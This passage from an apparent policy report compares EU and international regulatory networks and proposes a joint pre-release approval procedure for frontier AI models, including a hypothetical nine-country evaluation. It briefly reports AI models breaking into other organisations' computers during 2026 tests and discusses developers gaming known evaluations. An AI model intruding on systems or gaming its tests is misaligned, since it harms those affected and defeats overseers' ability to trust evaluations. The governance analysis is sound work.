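The contrast between medicines and GM crops seems to support the idea that expert votes can settle scientific disputes but not political ones. EMA's expert committee regularly reaches conclusions, whereas governments deadlock on GM crops even when EFSA finds no safety problem. *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2017) found that public opinion, party politics and economic interests influenced the governments' votes.

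The GM votes aren't really votes among experts, though. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska (2022), in *EU Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*, found that senior officials and ministries still gave national delegates political instructions after the 2015 reform. National officials in the same field decide by consensus except on product approvals, so they can evidently work together on technical questions when they don't have to approve a particular crop.

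The data protection case contradicts the proposition more directly. Regulators voted on whether Meta should pay a fine, which was largely a judgement about how severe the response should be. The vote settled the matter because the regulators were independent of their governments and needed only a majority that they could realistically reach. EMA's experts likewise made a value judgement when they decided which patients should be allowed to take the known risks of lecanemab.

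The voting rule also affects whether governments can reach a decision. Under the simple majority that the data protection board uses in its second vote, the 17 governments that supported glyphosate could have renewed it, and the 19 that opposed maize 1507 could have rejected it. Governments might have voted differently under another rule, but the high threshold explains part of what looks like an unresolvable political conflict.

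A vote can end a procedure without persuading those who lost. After being outvoted, Germany spent years challenging ACER's method in court. Majone gives a more extreme example from the mad cow crisis, when the German and French governments refused to abide by a Commission decision to lift the ban on British beef exports.

### Courts and binding decisions

Courts corrected joint decisions on the alcohol-dependence drug Hopveus and on ACER's electricity method. In the Synthon case, they enforced Britain's duty to recognise another country's approval. These cases support the view that a binding decision needs a body that courts can hold to account.

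An agreement between regulators can exceed their powers. In 1991 the Commission and the US Department of Justice signed an agreement to cooperate on competition cases. France challenged it, and in 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the act by which the Commission had concluded it, because the power to conclude such an agreement belonged to the Council. According to Majone, the Council eventually approved the agreement, but the authorities still couldn't share confidential information, which greatly limited its use.

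The shutdown of Fable 5 counts against the proposition, because a government with enough power over a company doesn't need judicial review to make its order effective. The American directive took effect worldwide before any court had reviewed it, and users abroad had no common court to turn to. Maize 1507 shows the opposite problem, because winning in court didn't get the company its authorisation.

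So an order can have practical effect without courts. Courts matter more when countries agree in advance to obey decisions they may oppose, because judicial review gives them some assurance that a majority will stay within its powers. Majone argues that judges can check this without redoing the scientific work. If an agency has to consult, keep a record and give reasons, a court can check whether it acted arbitrarily.

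He was less convincing about the EU's limits on delegation. In 2000 he described the Meroni doctrine as out of step with regulatory practice and effectively overruled, but the 2014 short-selling judgment showed that it still sets limits.

### Slaughter: cooperation through persuasion

In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) argues that networks of national officials can help govern the world without a central government. Some networks exchange information, some help their members enforce the law, and others make national rules more alike. Their members influence one another through expertise, persuasion and reputation, then use their legal powers at home. Slaughter says that even an international body with formal authority over national officials has no means of enforcing its decisions against them.

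This describes the African medicine reviews well, since their recommendations bind no one. It also fits the international AI testing network.

Slaughter also draws on Kal Raustiala's research, which found that networks tend to spread rules from stronger regulators to weaker ones. The American securities regulator, for example, trained hundreds of foreign officials each year in its own approach. This can improve regulation in countries with little experience, but when the authority that others rely on makes a mistake, they can repeat it, as happened with the MAX.

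The theory works less well for binding EU decisions. Ireland fined Meta because the law obliged it to, after the other regulators had failed to persuade it. These exceptions show that some networks have more than soft power, but they don't defeat Slaughter's argument that networks are often useful, since she acknowledges that she has to generalise from clusters of examples rather than systematic evidence.

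### Majone: independence and credible promises

Majone points out that a government can promise to follow a policy for many years, but the government elected after it may abandon the policy. Delegating the policy to an independent body makes the promise more credible, because politicians can't easily change each decision. A central bank with a strong commitment to low inflation is the standard example.

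EMA fits this account closely. Governments nominate its national experts, but Majone argues that these experts still have an interest in building an international reputation for good science. He thinks networks like EMA's also need mutual trust, professional staff and a common approach to regulation. The shortage of reviewers in several African authorities helps explain why a shared procedure alone isn't enough.

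Independence explains less about data protection, where Ireland's regulator was legally independent but slow in large cases and, in other regulators' view, too lenient.

Majone argues that agencies have no special expertise in resolving conflicts between values, so elected or other political bodies should be able to overrule them. But he thinks overruling an agency should be politically difficult and done in public. The GM procedure is nearly the opposite, because a government can quietly abstain instead of supporting a product that EFSA considers safe.

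### Sabel and Zeitlin: learning from differences

Sabel and Zeitlin see national differences as a source of information. In what they call experimentalist governance, countries agree on broad goals, try different ways of reaching them and report their results. Other regulators review those results, and the group then revises its methods or even its goals. This approach suits situations where nobody knows the best solution in advance and no single participant can impose one.

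Of the cases here, electricity best fits the account in *United in Diversity* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2021), which used interviews and official documents to trace how European rules developed. It found that the rules became more uniform but stayed open to revision as regulators learned from applying them. This finding fits the repeated amendments to the Core region's methods. It explains less well why Germany and ACER fought for years over internal power lines, a dispute that was also about who would bear the costs.

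GM crops are a harder case for the theory. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska found that exchanges of information between national experts were useful but did little to help governments resolve their disagreements over approvals. Because countries that have opted out of cultivation can still vote on whether others may grow a crop, she suggests returning cultivation decisions entirely to national governments and studying the results more closely. Mampuys's (2021) thesis, *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem*, instead calls for making the decision process more openly political.

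Information sharing can also become a formality. Sabel and Zeitlin describe Stijn Smismans's study of the EU's workplace safety agency, in which an interviewee said that national representatives cared mainly about how the agency's reports presented their own country and were hardly interested in what the others had done. Regulators need both comparative data and a reason to learn from it.

The evidence for the theory is still limited. Sabel and Zeitlin say their 2007 study describes how the institutions were designed and doesn't fully assess whether they work. Rhodes, in *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, notes considerable disagreement about how widespread this form of governance is.

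### Who can hold a network to account?

A network may make good decisions and still leave the public unsure whom to blame for a bad one. Majone favours networks built around independent agencies but criticises the EU's committee system for opaque procedures and poor accountability. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, urges caution about the claim that regulators can provide effective global governance by cooperating directly. Ahdieh (2016), in *Coordination and Conflict*, describes how academic enthusiasm for regulatory networks surged and then collapsed.

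The defenders disagree about how to answer these concerns. Slaughter wants national officials to remain the "accountable core" of international cooperation, which keeps a link to domestic politics. Sabel and Zeitlin place more weight on peer review, in which a regulator has to explain its choices to others who know enough to recognise a poor explanation.

Peer review can expose technical mistakes, as the international review of the MAX did. It offers less protection when the regulators share the same assumptions or keep their reasoning secret. The critics' concerns apply especially to the GM votes and the data protection decisions, because in both it is hard to tell who is responsible for the result.

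EMA now answers part of the criticism by publishing dissenting opinions with the members' names. During the legislative review of 2001 to 2004, seven members of one of its committees had to write to the European Parliament to ask that minority views be made public.

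## A joint procedure for frontier models

National authorities could borrow much of a joint procedure for approving frontier models from medicines, data protection and aviation regulation. They would have to adapt nearly all of it, because frontier models differ from drugs and aircraft in who makes them, how evaluators test them and what can happen to them after release.

### How frontier models differ

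Few companies can build a frontier model, so a joint procedure would receive few applications. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected international rules to concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. According to the research institute Epoch AI, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, has come from the United States since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If the developer's home country always led the evaluation, as in aviation, the American authority would do nearly all the work on the most capable models and other authorities would get little practice.

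Evaluators also have to keep some of their tests secret, because an AI developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. A drug company, by contrast, can't make its drug work better by learning the design of a trial in advance. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator builds up a private set of tests and doesn't tell the company which of its experiments officials will repeat. In a joint procedure, any authority that holds the private tests could leak them, and an authority that never sees them has to trust the others' results.

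A model's abilities can grow after release even if its weights stay the same. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason step by step), which immediately improved every sufficiently capable model. Someone can also connect a model to better software tools or train it further. Approval therefore has to cover the conditions of use as well as the weights, or it would soon be out of date.

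Models with downloadable weights limit what authorities can achieve by refusing approval. Since January 2026, the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If the authorities refused a closed model, one of similar overall ability might be available to download four months later. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could spread sooner or later than that.

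Some of the risk arises before release. A developer can use an unreleased model internally, for example to write software or do AI research. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which a rule about releases would not have covered.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports. The EU allows up to 210 days, or 30 weeks, to evaluate a new medicine, excluding clock stops. At the median pace, the lead would change hands four times in that period.

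This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a model can stay useful and profitable long after it loses first place. The four-month lag of downloadable models is a more serious objection to a slow procedure. Authorities could still be deciding on a closed model after 210 days, about seven months, when people had already been downloading one of similar ability for weeks.

The 2024 proposals assumed the industry would move more slowly than it has. *Certified Safe* expected each developer to release a new generation every one to two years, and Belfield thought the few companies capable of frontier training runs could manage them only once or twice a year.

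Authorities could save time by starting their work during training, which takes several months. They can use that time to agree on the tests, check the developer's security and prepare their access to the model. A review of six to eight weeks after training then seems feasible, though no group of countries has tried it. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but American officials don't have to reconcile their findings with anyone else's.

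### *Certified Safe*: aircraft certification for models

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's type certification to AI. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration takes the FAA's place, and the developer must pass a gate at the end of each phase before releasing the model.

1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing power it intends to use. Normally only models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, go through the rest of the process.
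2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, forecasts its abilities at several points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are good enough for a model of that ability.
3. **Training.** The developer tests intermediate versions against its forecasts. If the model is far more capable than predicted, the regulator can demand better security or halt the training. Meanwhile the two sides draw up a "certification basis", which lists the requirements for release, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one.
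4. **Proof.** The developer runs the experiments. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them and can add its own. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the developer may release it. Any other release is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer and the regulator keep testing the model with the newest tools and techniques.

A developer has good reason to forecast its model's abilities honestly, because predicting too much ability means paying for security it doesn't need, and predicting too little risks a halt in training.

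The list of requirements is the weak point. Aviation rules are so specific that they require emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after a landing, yet the Airbus A380 still needed 32 special conditions for its unusual features. Regulators have no comparable rulebook for AI. *Certified Safe* doesn't try to write one, on the grounds that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the document itself.

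The 737 MAX also makes aviation a less reassuring model. As in aviation, the developer would run most of the tests. But the regulator would secretly choose which experiments to repeat, giving it better protection against selective reporting than EASA had in 2017.

The proposal is for one country. Several authorities could make it joint by sitting on the board that oversees each project and issuing the deployment card together. They would find it much harder to control training jointly than to control release, because only the country where the data centre stands can enforce a halt.

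### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries rather than models or companies. National regulators would license frontier models, their developers and large data centres under common minimum standards. The organisation would check whether each country's rules met those standards and whether the country enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

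A stricter version would certify a country only if its own law contained these trade bans. Treaty members are usually tempted to leave enforcement to one another, but under this version enforcement happens by default, and members that want to avoid it have to agree to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could break down if a major market left.

The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of small states that can't afford their own experts. The countries with the most advanced AI industries might have reserved seats on its board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the IAEA. Trager and colleagues worry that a government could use inspections to learn about a rival's best companies, which is one reason they leave contact with developers mainly to domestic regulators.

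Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could begin with just a few major players. Without the United States, though, the import ban would leave members with models several months behind the most capable ones. Belfield would likewise let a country import advanced chips only if its AI regulation was certified. That would give a group a lot of power if the United States belonged to it, but probably very little otherwise.

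Certification also doesn't produce a joint decision about any particular model. If one certified regulator wrongly approved a model, its partners could repeat the mistake, as aviation regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Certification seems more useful for choosing lead evaluators. Authorities could agree, for instance, that only those that have passed an outside audit may lead an assessment.

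### Which design elements carry over

EMA's use of paired evaluators would also work well for frontier models. Both EMA teams read the company's file, but two AI authorities could each test the model itself. They should first agree on what counts as a failure, then build their tests separately. Finding two capable authorities may be difficult. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a forum based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy AI, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents.

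The limited grounds for objection need rewriting for AI, because "potential serious risk to public health" would cover almost any worry about a frontier model. An objector should have to identify a dangerous ability that the lead evaluators missed, a safeguard that failed, or a legal threshold that the model exceeded. Limiting objections further would be unsafe while the tests are still immature.

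Deadlines would also work for frontier models, but what happens when one passes without a decision has to depend on the type of release. If the request is to publish weights, the developer should not be allowed to publish. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the default could be access for a limited group of vetted users. Neither side would be satisfied with that for long, so both would have a reason to finish the review.

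A binding vote can work if it is held among independent authorities and the required majority is realistic, as in data protection. A vote of ministers under the EU's population rule would probably end in deadlock, as happened with GM crops.

Decision by an agency is harder to adapt to frontier models. Inside the EU, the law would have to give the agency precise criteria, and elsewhere a treaty would first have to create the agency. It would be easier to let an agency settle disputes about test methods, as ACER does for electricity, and decide on releases by vote.

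Letting a country opt out of a joint approval would mostly fail to protect it, because someone abroad could still use the model to plan an attack on it. Opt-outs make more sense for particular uses. A country could, for example, bar an approved model from its schools or courts.

Emergency suspension carries over for models on the developer's servers and largely fails for published weights.

Companies and governments need a right of appeal, as in other sectors, but with two changes. The court needs judges who are allowed to see secret tests. A developer should also have to wait a few weeks between getting approval and publishing a model's weights, so that a government that opposed the approval can ask the court to intervene first.

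### Amending the AI Act

The EU could amend the AI Act again to turn the Commission's supervision of models into a power to approve them. The change would presumably have the same legal basis as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act under Article 114 of the EU treaty. That article allows common rules for the internal market. The Council can adopt such laws by qualified majority, so a few reluctant governments couldn't prevent the change.

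The Commission would sign each approval. The amendment would have to forbid developers to release a model in the systemic-risk class without permission, let a national authority lead each evaluation, and give the others a right to object and vote. Most of this would apply directly in all 27 countries. National parliaments would mainly have to provide money and staff, and perhaps make their authorities more independent. Rules on a company's internal use of a model may be harder to base on Article 114, because a model that only its developer uses isn't on the market.

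If the United States objected, the EU could still enforce the rule on sales in Europe, and a developer would have to submit its model or give up its European customers. The US government could also forbid the developer to submit the model, much as it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain in September 2026. The EU would then have to go without the model or waive its own rule.

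### A treaty among willing countries

A treaty could include countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore, which all signed the September 2026 call for control. In many countries, parliament would have to approve the treaty. Each national authority could issue its own model approvals in line with the joint decision, so no new international body would have to sign them.

National law would have to change much more than under the EU route. Each country would have to require approval for frontier models, make its authority carry out decisions it voted against, protect other countries' secrets, and name a court for appeals. EU members probably couldn't join separately, because the AI Act puts the Commission alone in charge of models. The EU itself would have to become a party, with the Council's agreement.

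The members would also have to agree on which models to examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the AI they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The thresholds in published proposals also differ widely. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations as an example, which is a hundredth of the figure in *Certified Safe*.

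If a developer's home country stayed out, the treaty's members would face the same choice as the EU, but they would have less influence over the developer if their combined market were small. The members could make cooperation easier by sending their evaluators to the developer's premises, so that the weights never left the home country. The model would remain available abroad in any case, and some people in member countries would find ways to use it.

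China is the other important home country, and experts there don't seem opposed to testing before release. The World Internet Conference's report, which a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher co-led, recommends such tests where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations. But the report doesn't represent the Chinese government, and coordinating evaluations is a much weaker commitment than accepting a binding vote.

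### A worked example with nine countries

This case is hypothetical, including the countries, the developer and all the test results.

Nine countries, called A to I, have a combined population of 300 million and a treaty that requires them to approve frontier models jointly. An American developer wants to offer a new model there from its own servers, without publishing the weights. The United States isn't a member but allows the tests. The treaty's secretariat draws two lead evaluators, C and E, by lot from the authorities that have passed an audit.

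| Date in 2029 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The developer announces the model during training; C and E start planning the tests |
| 3 September | The developer delivers the finished model and the clock starts |
| 24 September | C and E submit separate reports |
| 28 September | C and E send a combined report to the other seven |
| 8 October | Deadline for objections |
| 18 October | Deadline for answers and repeat tests |
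| 22 October | Vote |

The review takes 49 days from delivery to vote, about as long as a leading model usually stays in front.

Country F objects that C and E tested the model's hacking ability with outdated software. Using a newer commercial tool, F's evaluators got the model to complete a simulated attack on a company network in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of 40 in the lead evaluators' test. C and E repeat the test with F's tool and get 11 of 40. The developer then blocks the tool's riskiest functions, the result falls back to 2 of 40, and F withdraws its objection.

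Country B objects to the safeguards against biological weapons. Under the treaty, they must block at least 99% of test attempts to get help with making a dangerous pathogen. They blocked 1,984 of 2,000 attempts, or 99.2%. B points out that with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 98.7% to 99.5%, so the safeguards may not meet the requirement. C and E reply that the best estimate is above 99%. Running roughly four times as many attempts might settle the matter, but each one needs a human expert and there isn't time before the vote. The treaty doesn't specify how certain the authorities must be, so each has to decide for itself.

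Country A's intelligence service has learned that a criminal group found a way around the hacking safeguards of the developer's previous model, but A won't reveal how it knows. It shows the technique to security-cleared staff from C and E, who try it on the new model. The technique works in 9 of 100 attempts. The developer receives enough detail to fix the fault, and in a second test the technique fails every time. The other six authorities see only the two results and a statement signed by C and E.

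This is probably the best way to use such evidence, because an authority can judge a test result without knowing where the idea for the test came from. The six still have to trust C and E to report the result accurately.

On 22 October, six authorities vote to approve the model. B votes against approval because of the pathogen result. H, a country of 8 million people, also votes against because it won't rely on a test it hasn't seen. A abstains because its intelligence service doubts that the fix will last but can't explain why in public.

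| Vote | Countries | Population |
|---|---|---|
| For | C, D, E, F, G, I | 147 million (49%) |
| Against | B, H | 73 million (24%) |
| Abstaining | A | 80 million (27%) |

If the treaty requires consensus, one vote against keeps the model off the market. If it requires two-thirds of the nine authorities, the model needs six votes and gets exactly six, so the developer can release it in all nine countries, including B and H.

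Under the EU's population-weighted rule, approval would require at least five of the nine countries, together holding at least 65% of the population. The supporters have enough countries but only 49% of the population, so approval fails. The opponents are even further from the majority needed to reject the model, so it stays off the market by default. If A had voted for approval, the supporters would have had 76% of the population, enough for approval.

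The two-thirds rule seems the best of the three. Consensus lets H decide for 300 million people, and the population rule lets A block the model without giving a reason. But the two-thirds rule lets six countries with less than half the population oblige the others to admit a model that may not meet the treaty's safety limit.

Suppose the two-thirds rule applies and the developer releases the model on 29 October. On 21 November, a university in F reports that a software agent built after the review lets the model complete the simulated attack in 31 of 40 attempts. F suspends the model the next day. C and E confirm the finding within four days, and under the treaty their confirmation extends the suspension to all nine countries for two weeks. The developer cuts off access there within hours.

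The authorities then have to vote on whether to keep the suspension. If this took the same population-weighted majority as an approval, another abstention by A could put the model back on sale by default. Stopping a dangerous model should take fewer votes than releasing one, and a simple majority of five would be reasonable.

The suspension doesn't protect F completely, because someone in the United States can still use the model to attack a hospital in F. Publishing the weights in October would have made the suspension almost useless. Authorities should therefore decide separately whether to allow publication of the weights, after a period of restricted use. In this case, just over three weeks of use was enough to reveal the danger.

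### Objections to a joint procedure

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an early proposal for an international AI organisation, predicted that states would be reluctant to delegate decisions on a technology with military uses. It still concluded that a body with binding powers would be better suited to regulating AI.

This reluctance makes sense for the United States, but most other countries have less control to lose. They had no say in the shutdown of Fable 5, and a joint procedure would at least give them a vote. A treaty can also exclude military systems and let a member leave. Even so, a government would sometimes have to admit a model that its own experts considered unsafe, as B did, and a country that can't accept this should not sign the treaty.

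Industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a serious danger when there are so few companies. Regulators would depend on them for access to models, experienced staff and perhaps fees. People from industry already contribute to the debate. Two of the 12 authors of the proposal to certify countries worked at Microsoft, although the paper doesn't necessarily represent their employers' views. The World Internet Conference's report lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. That doesn't make either document wrong, and developers know things that regulators need to learn. Public funding, private tests and published dissents would all reduce the companies' influence. Having two lead evaluators would also help, because a company would have to win over both.

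Developers would complain about a seven-week delay, since many of them stay in the lead no longer than that. The delay would matter less among competitors inside the group, because they would all have to wait. But rivals outside it could sell their models sooner, and hospitals and banks in member countries would get new defensive tools later than those elsewhere. The authorities could exempt minor updates, as the FAA and EASA do for minor changes to aircraft. They would need a quick test to confirm that an update is minor, because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Some delay would remain, and it is worth accepting only if the evaluators find dangers that developers miss. The authorities should publish the findings of each joint review so that outsiders can judge whether the wait was justified.

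A developer might also look for the most lenient evaluator, as makers of generic medicines can in the EU. Drawing the lead evaluators by lot takes that choice away from the developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests international monitoring where countries have reasons to undercut one another's rules. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy in export controls, which makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for a willing seller. AI authorities could similarly agree not to approve a model individually after the group has refused it.

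The procedure does not stop a developer from launching first in a country outside the group, or an authority inside the group from testing less thoroughly because its government wants AI investment. Paired reports would expose the less thorough testing over time. If one authority repeatedly misses faults that its partners find, the secretariat can remove it from the list of lead evaluators.
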